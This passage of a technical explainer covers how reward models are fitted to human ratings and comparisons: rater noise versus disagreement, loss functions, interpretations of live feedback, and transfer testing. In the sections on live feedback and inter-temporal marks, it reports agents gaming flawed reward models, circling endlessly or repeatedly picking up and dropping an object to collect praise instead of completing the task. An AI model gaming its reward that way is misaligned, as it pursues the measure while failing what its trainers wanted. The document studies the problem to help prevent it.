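This left 22 raters and 4,402 ratings, about two-thirds of the original number. The researchers then trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a trajectory step by step, to predict the scores. Its inputs included the robot's speed, its distance from people and any collisions. A language model also converted the task description into ten numbers for qualities such as urgency and risk.

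The model's predictions differed from single ratings by an average of 0.162 on test trajectories, but from the average rating by only 0.066 on held-out control questions. The gap suggests that much of the apparent error on the test set comes from differences between individual ratings.

Squared errors give a rough estimate of how much of the test error comes from differences between individual ratings. The expected squared error against one person's rating is the squared distance between the prediction and the average rating, plus the variance of individual ratings around that average. The mean squared error was 0.0477 on the test set and 0.0062 against the control averages. If the two sets of items were equally difficult, differences between individual ratings would account for 0.0415, or 87% of the test error. Even a perfect predictor of the average would then be off by about 0.2 on a typical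 rating.

But the two sets contain different items. There are only 15 control questions, and they may be easier to predict. The raters had also passed a screening based on those questions, so their averages may be unusually orderly. A fair test would use the control answers to compare the model with both single ratings and averages on the same items.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) makes such a comparison in another field, with four people and an automatic judge labelling the same 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person and 0.73 against their majority answer, so such a gap can appear even when both comparisons use the same items.

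Confirming the gap for SocNav3 would still not explain why individual ratings differ. Averaging smooths out both careless slider movements and lasting differences between people who want robots to keep their distance and people who want them to hurry up. The resulting averages can be very stable. When *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its preference data into random halves, the halves gave nearly the same overall preferences, with a reliability of at least 0.966. The paper cautions that this figure is not a ceiling on human performance.

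### Does screening remove legitimate minority views?

A rater who always wants a robot to stay further away than most people do may answer every repeated SocNav3 question identically and still fall below the threshold for agreement with the group. Weighted kappa also falls when a rater ranks the trajectories as everyone else does but scores them all much lower. Because considerate movement is undefined, no independent test can show that such raters are wrong. Removing them raises agreement among the remaining raters, and a reader may mistake this effect of screening for a finding about how much people agree.

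Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues judged raters by both their self-agreement and their agreement with the group. With only five repeated questions, one or two changed answers can greatly alter a person's kappa, so a strict test of self-agreement could remove too many careful raters. The researchers therefore set that threshold very low and used agreement with the group as further evidence. They wanted to remove "erratic and atypical ratings" while keeping people who were slightly inconsistent but broadly shared the group's view.

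This justifies removing erratic ratings, but not atypical ones. A threshold of 0.2 is lenient, so it may have caught mostly careless people. However, the researchers do not say how many of the 12 people they discarded at this stage failed only the group test, and that number would show how serious the objection is. They also say that the screening makes the data more representative, but this is true only if the aim is to represent the typical view. That aim is defensible for a benchmark that has to rank robots on a single scale, but less so for a robot that will live with a particular person.

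In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) weight raters by self-agreement alone. They asked ten people, chosen for their very different profiles, which actions they would like a robot to take in 1,800 situations. Twenty situations appeared twice, unmarked. Each person's weight in the overall results is the share of their choices that stayed the same on these repeats, so someone can disagree with all the others and keep full weight.

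The method is fairer to minorities but weak at detecting carelessness. Participants selected an average of 2.24 of the five available actions. Someone selecting at random at that rate would repeat about half of their choices by chance, and so would keep about half the weight of a perfectly consistent person. A measure corrected for chance, such as kappa, would fix this.

Statistical models can also misclassify minority views as poor work. *NUTMEG* (2025) proposes a method that estimates each annotator's competence and separate answers for subgroups. In its simulations, the competence estimates were about equally accurate for majority and minority annotators, while traditional models could underrate good annotators when groups disagreed systematically. The method's estimates of how often groups disagreed were less accurate when there was a lot of spam, or when disagreement was very rare or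 very common.

Screening annotators for self-agreement can also skew the results. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

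Part of this link may be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But filtering such data for quality will also make the resulting reward model stricter, and it is still unknown whether filtering improves the model.

### Why people disagree about text

Researchers have increasingly treated variation in labels as information. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that annotators' views cannot all be valid. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, traces variation to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random variation from systematic differences that a model could learn.

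For chat assistants, the most detailed study is *Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. They recovered the individual labels behind the published averages in two existing datasets of human judgments. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer in about 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers, unless all the preferences were slight. This applied to 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

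The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several. The most common were:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors or broken output in the answers | 14% | 24% |
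| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

In MultiPref, another 20% involved a choice between two ways of refusing a request. The researchers attribute more than 75% of disagreements to factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts, and conclude that most reflect personal preference rather than annotator error. For example, annotators in the samples often disagree about how much detail they want, whereas reward models are known for favouring long answers.

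The samples show what the answers had in common and where they differed, but not whether each annotator would make the same choice again. If two answers differ mainly in length, one person may firmly want the short one, while another doesn't care and picks at random. Both cases would go under "length". Excluding pairs with only slight preferences makes indecision less likely, but asking annotators the same questions again would give better evidence. The three researchers who classified the causes agreed only moderately with each other, with a kappa of about 0.6.

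Each pair in MultiPref has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. Among pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

This looks like a difference between experts and ordinary people, but random error can produce a similar figure. In the worked example with 73% agreement, two groups that were each unanimous would choose opposite winners about 7% of the time if all pairs were equally hard, and about 11% if raters guessed at random on the hard ones. MultiPref also allows ties, so the match is only approximate. To show that the groups really differ, researchers would need to check whether they disagree more than two random pairs of experts do. The two groups produced the same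 overall ranking of the six chatbots in the dataset, but a ranking averages over thousands of labels, whereas a reward model learns from each one.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at why people contradict themselves in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people rated from 0 to 100. They found 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person probably had no opinion in 25 of these cases. For example, one annotator rated a plain "Hello" and its routine reply 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to form a preference on the spot. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer first seemed balanced and later evasive.

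The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases illustrate what inconsistency can look like but can't be used to estimate how common it is. They also suggest different remedies. It is better to drop "Hello", since asking more people to rate it would only give a precise average of meaningless scores. For the role-model question, developers could ask about balance and directness separately.

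### A procedure for new data

Developers can build the necessary checks into data collection from the beginning:

1. Repeat some items. Show them to the same person again days later, unmarked and in reverse order. About 300 repeats across all raters are enough to estimate overall self-agreement to within roughly five points. Five repeats per person can expose only extreme carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that duplicates can be a better check on annotators than comparison with expert labels, provided that careful annotators rarely contradict themselves. That is more likely on clear pairs than on close ones.
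2. Give some items to several raters, and keep every individual label with an anonymous rater code. Jha could not use the published version of HelpSteer2 because it contains only averages.
3. Estimate the noise ceiling as a range. One estimate should assume that the model gives everyone the same answer, and another that it knows who is judging. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) sets a useful standard for emotion labels: it claims that a classifier has reached a given share of the ceiling only if this holds under the most conservative estimates.
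4. Ask a few raters to explain their answers, especially on items where people are consistent with themselves but disagree with others.

Developers should consider the explanations first when deciding what to do. If people understood the question differently, developers should rewrite it and collect new labels, because averaging the labels or modelling groups of raters cannot fix the problem that people answered different questions.

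If raters understood the question the same way but agree with their own earlier labels only about as often as they agree with other raters' labels, most of the variation is error and averaging is appropriate. In the worked example, a single label is right 84% of the time, the majority of three labels 93% and the majority of five 97%. These gains are smaller on pairs where raters' choices are close to random, and it may be better to record those pairs as ties.

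If raters agree with themselves much more often than with each other, averaging their labels trains the model on the majority's preference. Developers may still choose this for a product that has to behave the same way for everyone, but they should say so. Otherwise they can model individuals or groups, or fit the reward model with a loss that represents the split. In the middle row of the first table, knowing the rater raises the ceiling from 84% to 92%. Achieving that gain requires enough labels from each person or group and, for new users, patterns that also hold for people outside the training data.

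## Fitting the reward model

Developers choose a loss, a formula that measures how poorly the reward model's scores predict the recorded labels, and adjust the model to reduce it. Every loss assumes something about how people produce labels. If that assumption is wrong, the scores can fit the labels well and still train a policy toward the wrong behavior.

### Losses for ratings

The simplest loss for ratings is the squared error, (U − rating)², where U is the model's score. With enough data, the score that minimises it is the item's average rating. Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and it assumes that a 4 means the same from every rater. Developers can relax the second assumption by fitting an offset for each rater, so that someone who always rates a point below everyone else doesn't lower the scores.

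An ordinal model also drops the assumption of equal steps between ratings. It places a cut point c_k for each rating k on the score axis and sets the probability that an answer with score U is rated k or higher to σ(U − c_k). The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. Suppose the cut point for a 4 is 0, the cut point for a 5 is 2, and an answer has a score of 1. The model then gives a 73% chance of at least a 4 and a 27% chance of a 5, which leaves 46% for exactly 4. If the rater gives a 4, the loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.77.

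Fitting separate cut points for each rater accounts for some raters being stricter than others. The same model handles graded comparisons if U becomes the difference between two scores, with cut points between grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". Developers can account for the shift in standards that Cooper and Yamagishi measured by fitting separate cut points for each stage of training and linking the stages with direct comparisons.

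### The loss for comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B to σ(U_A − U_B). Its loss is −ln σ(U_winner − U_loser), which is small when the model gave the rater's choice a high probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner's score is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2.

Suppose 84% of labels favour A. If the model gives A a probability p of winning, its average loss is −0.84 ln p − 0.16 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.84. The corresponding score difference is ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66. Because this minimum depends only on the vote share, the model learns the same score difference whether every rater makes a mistake 16% of the time or 16% of raters consistently prefer B.

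Data on several items can hint at whether a split reflects noise in each person's judgments or stable disagreement between people. If 84% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 16% rank them in exactly the reverse order, every pair splits 84 to 16. In a Bradley-Terry model, an 84% share corresponds to a score difference of 1.66. Score differences add, so if A leads B by 1.66 and B leads C by 1.66, A must lead C by 3.32, which implies a 97% share. The model therefore cannot fit all three pairs, and its best fit predicts 77% for A over B and for B over C, and 91% for A over C. Such a misfit can have other causes, so repeating questions to the same people is a better test.

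If every label favours A over B, increasing the difference between their scores always lowers the loss, so the scores can grow without limit. Developers therefore regularise the model. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They also trained several reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and averaged their normalised scores.

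A cruder alternative, the 0–1 loss, counts one error whenever the model fails to favour the winner of a comparison, regardless of the margin. A majority of 51% then has the same effect on the fitted scores as a majority of 99%. Gradient training cannot use this loss, because small changes to a neural network usually leave the number of errors unchanged, but it can help to build other kinds of model. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) uses both losses at different stages to learn how to score simulated jet flying. The method first fits one Bradley-Terry score to each whole flight, then grows a decision tree that divides the score among the moments of the flight. The tree uses 30 features, such as distance to another aircraft, and engineers can read its rules. The labels came from programs with known reward functions, so the experiments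 show that the method can recover a reward but not how well it captures a pilot's judgment.

### Mistaken and divided labels

When several people judge the same pair, developers sometimes keep only the majority's answer. This turns an 84–16 split into a unanimous one, and training pushes the scores as far apart as the model's constraints allow. A soft label uses the vote share as the target, so the loss for this pair reaches its minimum of 0.44 when the scores differ by 1.66. Training on each person's label separately has the same effect. Christiano and colleagues used soft labels for ties, giving half the weight to each clip.

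A loss can also allow for careless answers. The plain Bradley-Terry model implies that raters almost never choose a much worse clip, so a misclick on an easy pair produces a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which makes the probability of choosing A equal to 0.9σ(U_A − U_B) + 0.05, so it never falls below 5%.

Suppose the recorded winner's score is 6 points below the loser's. The plain loss is 6.0, and the adjusted loss is 2.95. The slope of the loss, which determines how strongly the label changes the scores, falls from nearly 1 to about 0.04. This limits the damage from a mistaken label, but it equally limits the influence of a correct label when the model is badly wrong, or of a label from a consistent minority. The adjustment also raises the score difference that fits an 84% vote share from 1.66 to 1.97, because it attributes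 some of the dissent to random answers.

Neither method shows which items divide people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat division as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or income. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, American aid for low-income students. To put numbers on the example, suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer one point less useful to 80% of users and twenty points more useful to the other 20%. This makes the answer 3.2 points more useful on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons with the answer that leaves the grant out, so its Bradley-Terry score is 1.39 lower.

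Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, this kind of fitting ranks items by their Borda count, the average probability that an item beats the others. Squared-error regression on people's utilities instead recovers the average utility, but it requires people to report the strength of their preferences on a common scale. Comparisons alone cannot always recover the average, a limit similar to the one Whitfill proved. The two rankings agree when the variation has the same well-behaved distribution for every item, so ordinary random rater error is fairly harmless to the ranking. Disagreement that is much stronger on some items than on others can change which item ranks first.

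Their remedy is a model that outputs a distribution of scores. In one version, each response has a mean m and a spread s, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An 84% vote share fits a mean difference of 1 with a combined spread of 1, and it fits a difference of 10 with a spread of 10 equally well. One pair cannot settle which is right, so the model has to infer the spread from how each response does against many others. A second version, the categorical model, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

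The researchers tested both on a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward models received no labels showing which criterion applied to each comparison. The researchers then gave the models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick an assistant into producing harmful content. The cautious scores in the table use the first percentile of the distribution instead of its average.

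| Reward model | Training labels | Ranks the harmful response higher | Matches raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
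| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself. With average scores, both new models ranked the harmful response higher more often than the single-score model did. The improvement came from using the cautious score, which is low for responses that one set of raters liked and the other would have rejected. Using it lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. These results come from reward models ranking ready-made responses, so they can be used to predict an assistant's behaviour but are not direct measurements of it.

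The distributions also helped diagnose hidden context. In the mean-and-spread model, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores when the labels concerned only helpfulness and 77% when they concerned only harmlessness, but just 53% for the combined data. Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational choices as hidden context too, so a wide distribution can come from rater error as well as from disagreement between raters.

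### What a "+1" means

When people score behaviour as it happens, developers have to decide what the score measures before they can choose a loss. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup to a table and someone presses "+1". The press could be a reward for that moment, a judgment that the action is good in the long run, or a sign that the robot is doing better than usual.

If "+1" is a reward, the program fits a model that predicts it, and the robot tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, show how this goes wrong when people give more praise than criticism. In the sessions they examined, 46 people trained agents on two tasks, and 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total. An agent may then find a loop, such as walking in a circle, that earns net positive reward on each round. If reaching the goal ends the episode,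 the agent collects more reward by staying in the loop than by reaching the goal.

The strength of this incentive depends on the discount factor γ, by which the agent multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. With γ = 1, an endless loop of net praise has infinite value. With γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is still worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, which may exceed any reward the trainer gives for reaching the goal.

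Knox and Stone tested this on a task in which a simulated car has to rock between two hills to reach the top of one. They trained new agents on 19 reward models, each fitted to one trainer's feedback, using different discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, all 19 reward models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. They watched agents trained on five of the reward models at γ = 1, and every one went round in circles. In all 19 cases, the agents collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were succeeding by the reward model's measure.

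The trainers had originally taught agents that considered only immediate feedback, and they may have adapted their feedback to that. A second experiment, in which people trained agents at the discount factor being tested, also supported heavy discounting. Knox and Stone (2014) later made tasks continue after the agent reached the goal, which reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, because the agent no longer gives up all future praise by finishing.

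TAMER, which Knox and Stone had developed earlier, treats "+1" as a judgment of an action's long-run value. It predicts the feedback for each available action and picks the action with the highest prediction, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Because TAMER does not add up praise over time, the agent has no added incentive to repeat a loop of praised actions. The method relies on people to consider the consequences of an action before pressing the button. It also learns which actions people approve of in each situation but not what they are trying to achieve, so a robot whose usual route is blocked has no learned goal it can use to plan another.

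*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduces COACH, an algorithm that interprets "+1" as an advantage, meaning the expected long-run result of an action minus that of the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. Suppose a robot can take three routes worth 2, 6 and 10. If it nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about +4. Once it nearly always takes the best route, the middle one has an advantage of about −4. A trainer who judges by advantage will therefore praise the middle route at first and criticise it later.

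People's feedback on a step also depends on what the learner did before. In an experiment with online participants, a virtual dog had to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The dog walked badly, acceptably or well in the first two episodes, depending on the group, and acceptably for everyone in the third. The first step of the third episode received an average of +9.8 after bad walks, −18.3 after acceptable ones and −10.8 after good ones. The advantage model predicts a rating near zero when the dog repeats its acceptable walk, but participants who saw this gave clearly negative ratings, perhaps because they wanted it to have improved by then.

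COACH uses the feedback to adjust the policy directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) explains that it starts from a standard update, which raises or lowers an action's probability in proportion to its advantage, and replaces the advantage with the person's feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant converges if feedback equals the advantage. Part of the reason is that the average advantage of the agent's own actions is zero by definition, so the extra credit an early action gets from feedback on later ones cancels out on average.

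COACH has no reward model, so someone has to be present whenever the agent learns, which is impractical for long training. But the dog experiment also points to a problem with fitting a reward model to such feedback. If the model takes only the situation and the action as input, early praise and later criticism for the same action look like rater error, even when the trainer has judged improvement by a constant standard. Trainers also tend to give less praise as an agent masters a task. TAMER treats this as a fall in the action's value and, in one robot experiment, could unlearn the behaviour.

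A "+1" can also be expressed as a comparison. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret praise as a preference for what the robot did over what the person expected it to do. The Bradley-Terry loss then applies, but computing it requires a record of what the person expected, and nobody keeps one.

### Turning marks into comparisons across time

Each mark from the DeepMind raters already compares two moments in the same episode, an earlier and a later one. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* fits the reward model to these comparisons with an inter-temporal Bradley-Terry method. The model gives each moment a score U, based on all the images and dialogue up to then. If the rater marked progress between the two moments, the loss is −ln σ(U_later − U_earlier). If the rater marked a setback, the two scores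 are swapped in the loss.

Suppose an agent picks up the right toy and then drops it, and the rater marks the pickup as positive and the drop as negative. If U rises by 0.8 across the positive mark, the loss is −ln σ(0.8) ≈ 0.37. If U falls by 0.3 across the negative mark, the loss is −ln σ(0.3) ≈ 0.55. If U had risen by 0.3 there instead, the loss would be about 0.85. Training would reduce the loss by making both the rise and the fall larger.

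The program applies this loss to every pair of moments with marks of only one sign between them. It ignores pairs with both positive and negative marks between them, because the marks don't show whether the agent was better or worse off overall. When there are no marks between two moments, it adds a penalty proportional to (U_later − U_earlier)², which keeps the score steady until something notable happens.

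Implementers should follow the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, because the equation in the main text has different signs. For a positive mark, the equation contains ln σ(U_earlier − U_later), with no minus sign in front. Maximising this expression, as is usual for a log-probability, would teach the model that a positive mark means things got worse. Minimising it moves the scores in the right direction, but the expression has no lower limit and its gradient grows as the gap between the scores widens, whereas the gradient of the correct loss shrinks once the model has the order right.

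To train the agent, the DeepMind team set the reward at each step to U(t+1) − U(t). These rewards add up to the final score minus the initial score, because the intermediate scores cancel. In the example, U goes from 0 to 0.8 and then to 0.5, so the rewards are +0.8 and −0.3, which total 0.5. If U depended only on the current state of the room, an agent that picked up a toy and put it back would end with the score it started with and earn nothing overall, however much raters liked to see toys picked up.

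This model's scores depend on the whole history, which weakens the guarantee. The model needs the history because the person may have given the instruction a minute ago, but using it also lets U differ between two moments when the room looks the same. If raters mark every pick-up but overlook some of the drops, the model can raise U at each pick-up and leave it unchanged at the drop. An agent that keeps picking up and dropping the object then gains each time. A score based only on the current state could not keep rising this way.

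Discounting also keeps rises and falls in U from cancelling exactly. The team used γ = 0.96, so if U rises by 0.8 and falls by 0.8 ten steps later, the round trip is worth about 0.27. Picking up the toy and keeping it is still better, since it earns 0.8 in discounted reward, while repeating the round trip forever earns about 0.48.

The 5.1 million marks cover 364,690 episodes. Some episodes are recordings of people working with people, which show long stretches of good behaviour. In others, a second person took over when the agent failed, so they show mistakes followed by corrections. An average of 1.2 raters marked each episode. With so little overlap, it is hard to tell from the data how much of the variation between raters is error and how much is disagreement.

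The team also created artificial negative examples. For each episode, with a probability of 0.33, they replaced the person's instruction with one from another episode or replaced something the agent had said. An agent that neatly places a ball in a box has failed if the instruction was to count the chairs, so the model cannot score well by rewarding neat placement alone. However, most of the swapped instructions are easy cases because they have nothing to do with the behaviour, so the model learns less from them about near misses, such as putting the cup on the right table but too close to the edge.

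As an alternative, the researchers trained a model to predict at each step whether a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none, and used its predictions as rewards. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained purely by imitation, but significantly worse than agents trained with the inter-temporal method. This is some evidence for treating marks as comparisons, although the two reward models also differed in other ways.

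### What comparisons leave undetermined

All the losses for plain comparisons depend only on differences between scores. If a language model's answers to one prompt have scores of 1 and 2, adding 100 to both changes neither the predicted preference nor the loss. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and when raters compare only answers to the same prompt, no amount of data will determine it. Scores of 7 for a condolence letter and 4 for a cooking tip therefore do not show that the letter is better.

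The fitted model still gives each answer a definite score. The overall level of the scores for a prompt depends on the network's starting point and how it generalises between prompts, and nobody has checked that level against a judgment. Developers should therefore be careful about deleting every training example below a fixed score, or comparing average scores for medical and legal questions. When training on a single prompt, a constant added to every answer's score is harmless because the best answer stays the same.

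The constant can do harm in tasks with many steps. Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards in each clip, so when two clips have equal length, adding the same amount to every step does not change the comparison. But the agent's episodes may vary in length. If the reward is a little too high at every step, the agent gains by prolonging the task, and if it is too low, by ending early. Christiano and colleagues normalised the rewards to an average of zero because the comparisons do not determine their level, but this convention does not reflect whether people want the agent to finish. In the inter-temporal method, the constant for an episode cancels out when the program subtracts one score from the next.

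Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the scores. Jeon and colleagues describe raters as approximately rational: the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × reward), and a larger β means the person chooses the better option more reliably. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference in reward multiplied by β. Doubling β has the same effect on the choices as doubling all the rewards, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether raters are careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. The difference of 1.66 therefore measures how predictable the choice is, not how much people would gain from the better option.

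Developers need other kinds of judgments to determine the missing quantities. Ratings can set the level of the scores, as when Zhao and colleagues used paintings with agreed ratings as reference points. Comparisons between answers to different prompts can also link their scores, if people find such comparisons meaningful. Measuring the strength of a preference requires a question like Whitfill's, which asks how much money an answer is worth.

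### What raters are assumed to judge

The formula for comparing clips also assumes that people judge only the reward collected within each clip, called its partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) argues that people also consider where the clip leads. Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step clip it walks towards the goal, and in another it walks away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

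They propose to measure each clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward an agent could still collect from that point. The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. If the logistic function is applied to the difference in regret, the model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

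The two models can favour opposite clips. In one of the paper's examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape reduces the second clip's reward, but the second clip has the lower regret.

Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret is enough to identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Preferences based on partial return do not guarantee this when raters never make errors, when episodes can vary in length, or when each clip contains a single step. Errors help because their rate shows how much better one clip is than another. On human preferences collected in a grid world, the regret model predicted people's choices more accurately than the partial return model and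 led to policies that better matched their interests.

The regret model assumes that raters recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely outside the raters' expertise. If the target is undefined, as with good writing, there may be no agreed best behaviour to measure a shortfall against. The model also assumes that raters judge decisions and disregard luck, so they would not prefer buying a lottery ticket just because it won.

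Reward learning based on partial return often works anyway, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people judge by regret and the program assumes partial return, the function it learns is approximately the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each situation and negative for all others. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can get a total of at most 0, which it achieves by always taking the best action. The mistake therefore doesn't change which policies are best, as long as the estimates are exact.

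The learned values are inexact, and comparing segments of equal length cannot show whether they are all too high or too low by the same amount. If the best action's learned value is slightly above 0 throughout a loop, the agent can accumulate reward by circling, like Knox and Stone's cars. The 2023 analysis finds that errors change the agent's behaviour only if the highest value in some situation differs from 0, and that the damage depends on how much reward a loop can yield. It recommends choosing the action with the highest learned value, as TAMER does, so that the errors don't add up.

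The same interpretation suits chat assistants. Standard training treats each answer as if the conversation ended there, even when the user will reply. This ignores the rest of the conversation if the score is a reward for that answer alone. An advantage already includes the answer's effects on later turns to the extent that the rater foresaw them, though a rater who sees one answer to an upset user may not foresee much.

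People might be able to judge a clip either by what happens in it alone or also by the position in which it leaves the agent. Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that training or interface design could influence which way people judge, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up this idea. The paper describes partial return as still attractive because it makes the reward function simpler to learn and much existing research builds on it. Developers who use partial return should at least tell raters which way to judge.

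## Testing the reward model in new contexts

Developers usually test a fitted reward model on comparisons they set aside at random before training. The model's accuracy on these comparisons indicates how well it predicts more labels of the same kind. Developers need a test designed for transfer to find out whether the model also works for another topic, other raters or another building.

### Why a random split does not test transfer

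Suppose 40 raters compare answers to 5,000 prompts, and the developers hold out every tenth comparison. The same raters, topics, instructions and chatbots then appear in both the training and held-out data. If these raters favour long answers, the reward model can learn this preference and do well on the held-out comparisons, even if people elsewhere prefer short answers. The overlap can be even closer in SocNav3, which contains versions of the same robot recording with and without walls, so a careless split would put near-copies in both sets.

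A transfer test changes one named thing and holds the rest fixed:

1. Choose a property, such as the topic, and keep every example with one value of it out of training. To test medical questions, for instance, remove all of them from the training data.
2. Use the same raters, instructions, answer format and chatbots for both topics. If doctors judge the medical answers and crowdworkers judge the others, a drop in accuracy could come from either change.
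3. Collect enough labels in the new context to train a second reward model there, on as many examples as the first.
4. Ask some raters to repeat judgments in both contexts, because they may be less consistent in one of them.
5. Swap the two contexts and repeat the test, since transfer can work better in one direction than in the other.

The number of new contexts matters as much as the number of labels. Ten thousand labels from three new raters show only how well the model predicts those three people's judgments. A common solution is to hold out each rater in turn, train on the others, and average the results.

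An invented example shows why the second reward model is necessary. A reward model learns from comparisons of travel advice and matches 74% of held-out labels on that topic. On condolence letters, judged by the same raters, it matches 61%. A model of the same design, trained on an equal number of comparisons of letters, matches 70%. The drop of 13 points then has two parts:

74 − 61 = (70 − 61) + (74 − 70) = 9 + 4

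Nine points of the drop are due to transfer, since a model trained on letters can reach 70%. The other four arise because letters are harder to predict, perhaps because raters judge them less consistently or because this kind of network judges them less well. Without the 70% figure, the developers might attribute the whole drop to transfer and try to fix what may partly be noise in the labels.

Guessing would match 50% of the labels. The model trained on letters does 20 points better than guessing, and the transferred model does 11 points better, which is 55% of that gain.

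Small tests are too imprecise for such a calculation. With 1,000 test pairs per topic, the four-point difference has a margin of error of about four points. The nine-point loss is easier to establish because both models are tested on the same pairs.

A reward model's accuracy can even rise in a new context while transfer fails. InstructGPT's second group of labellers, for example, agreed with one another more often than the group that produced the training data, which suggests a higher noise ceiling (the best accuracy a model could reach given the noise in the labels). A reward model could therefore match the new raters as often as the old ones and still be further below the ceiling.

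### New datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report all the numbers needed for this calculation in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They built reward models from two families of open language models, Llama and Qwen, training each on one dataset of human or automatic preferences and testing it on others without further training. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness and three concern harmlessness. The tables give the accuracy of the Llama models trained on the datasets' own labels, averaged over three runs.

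| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
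| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

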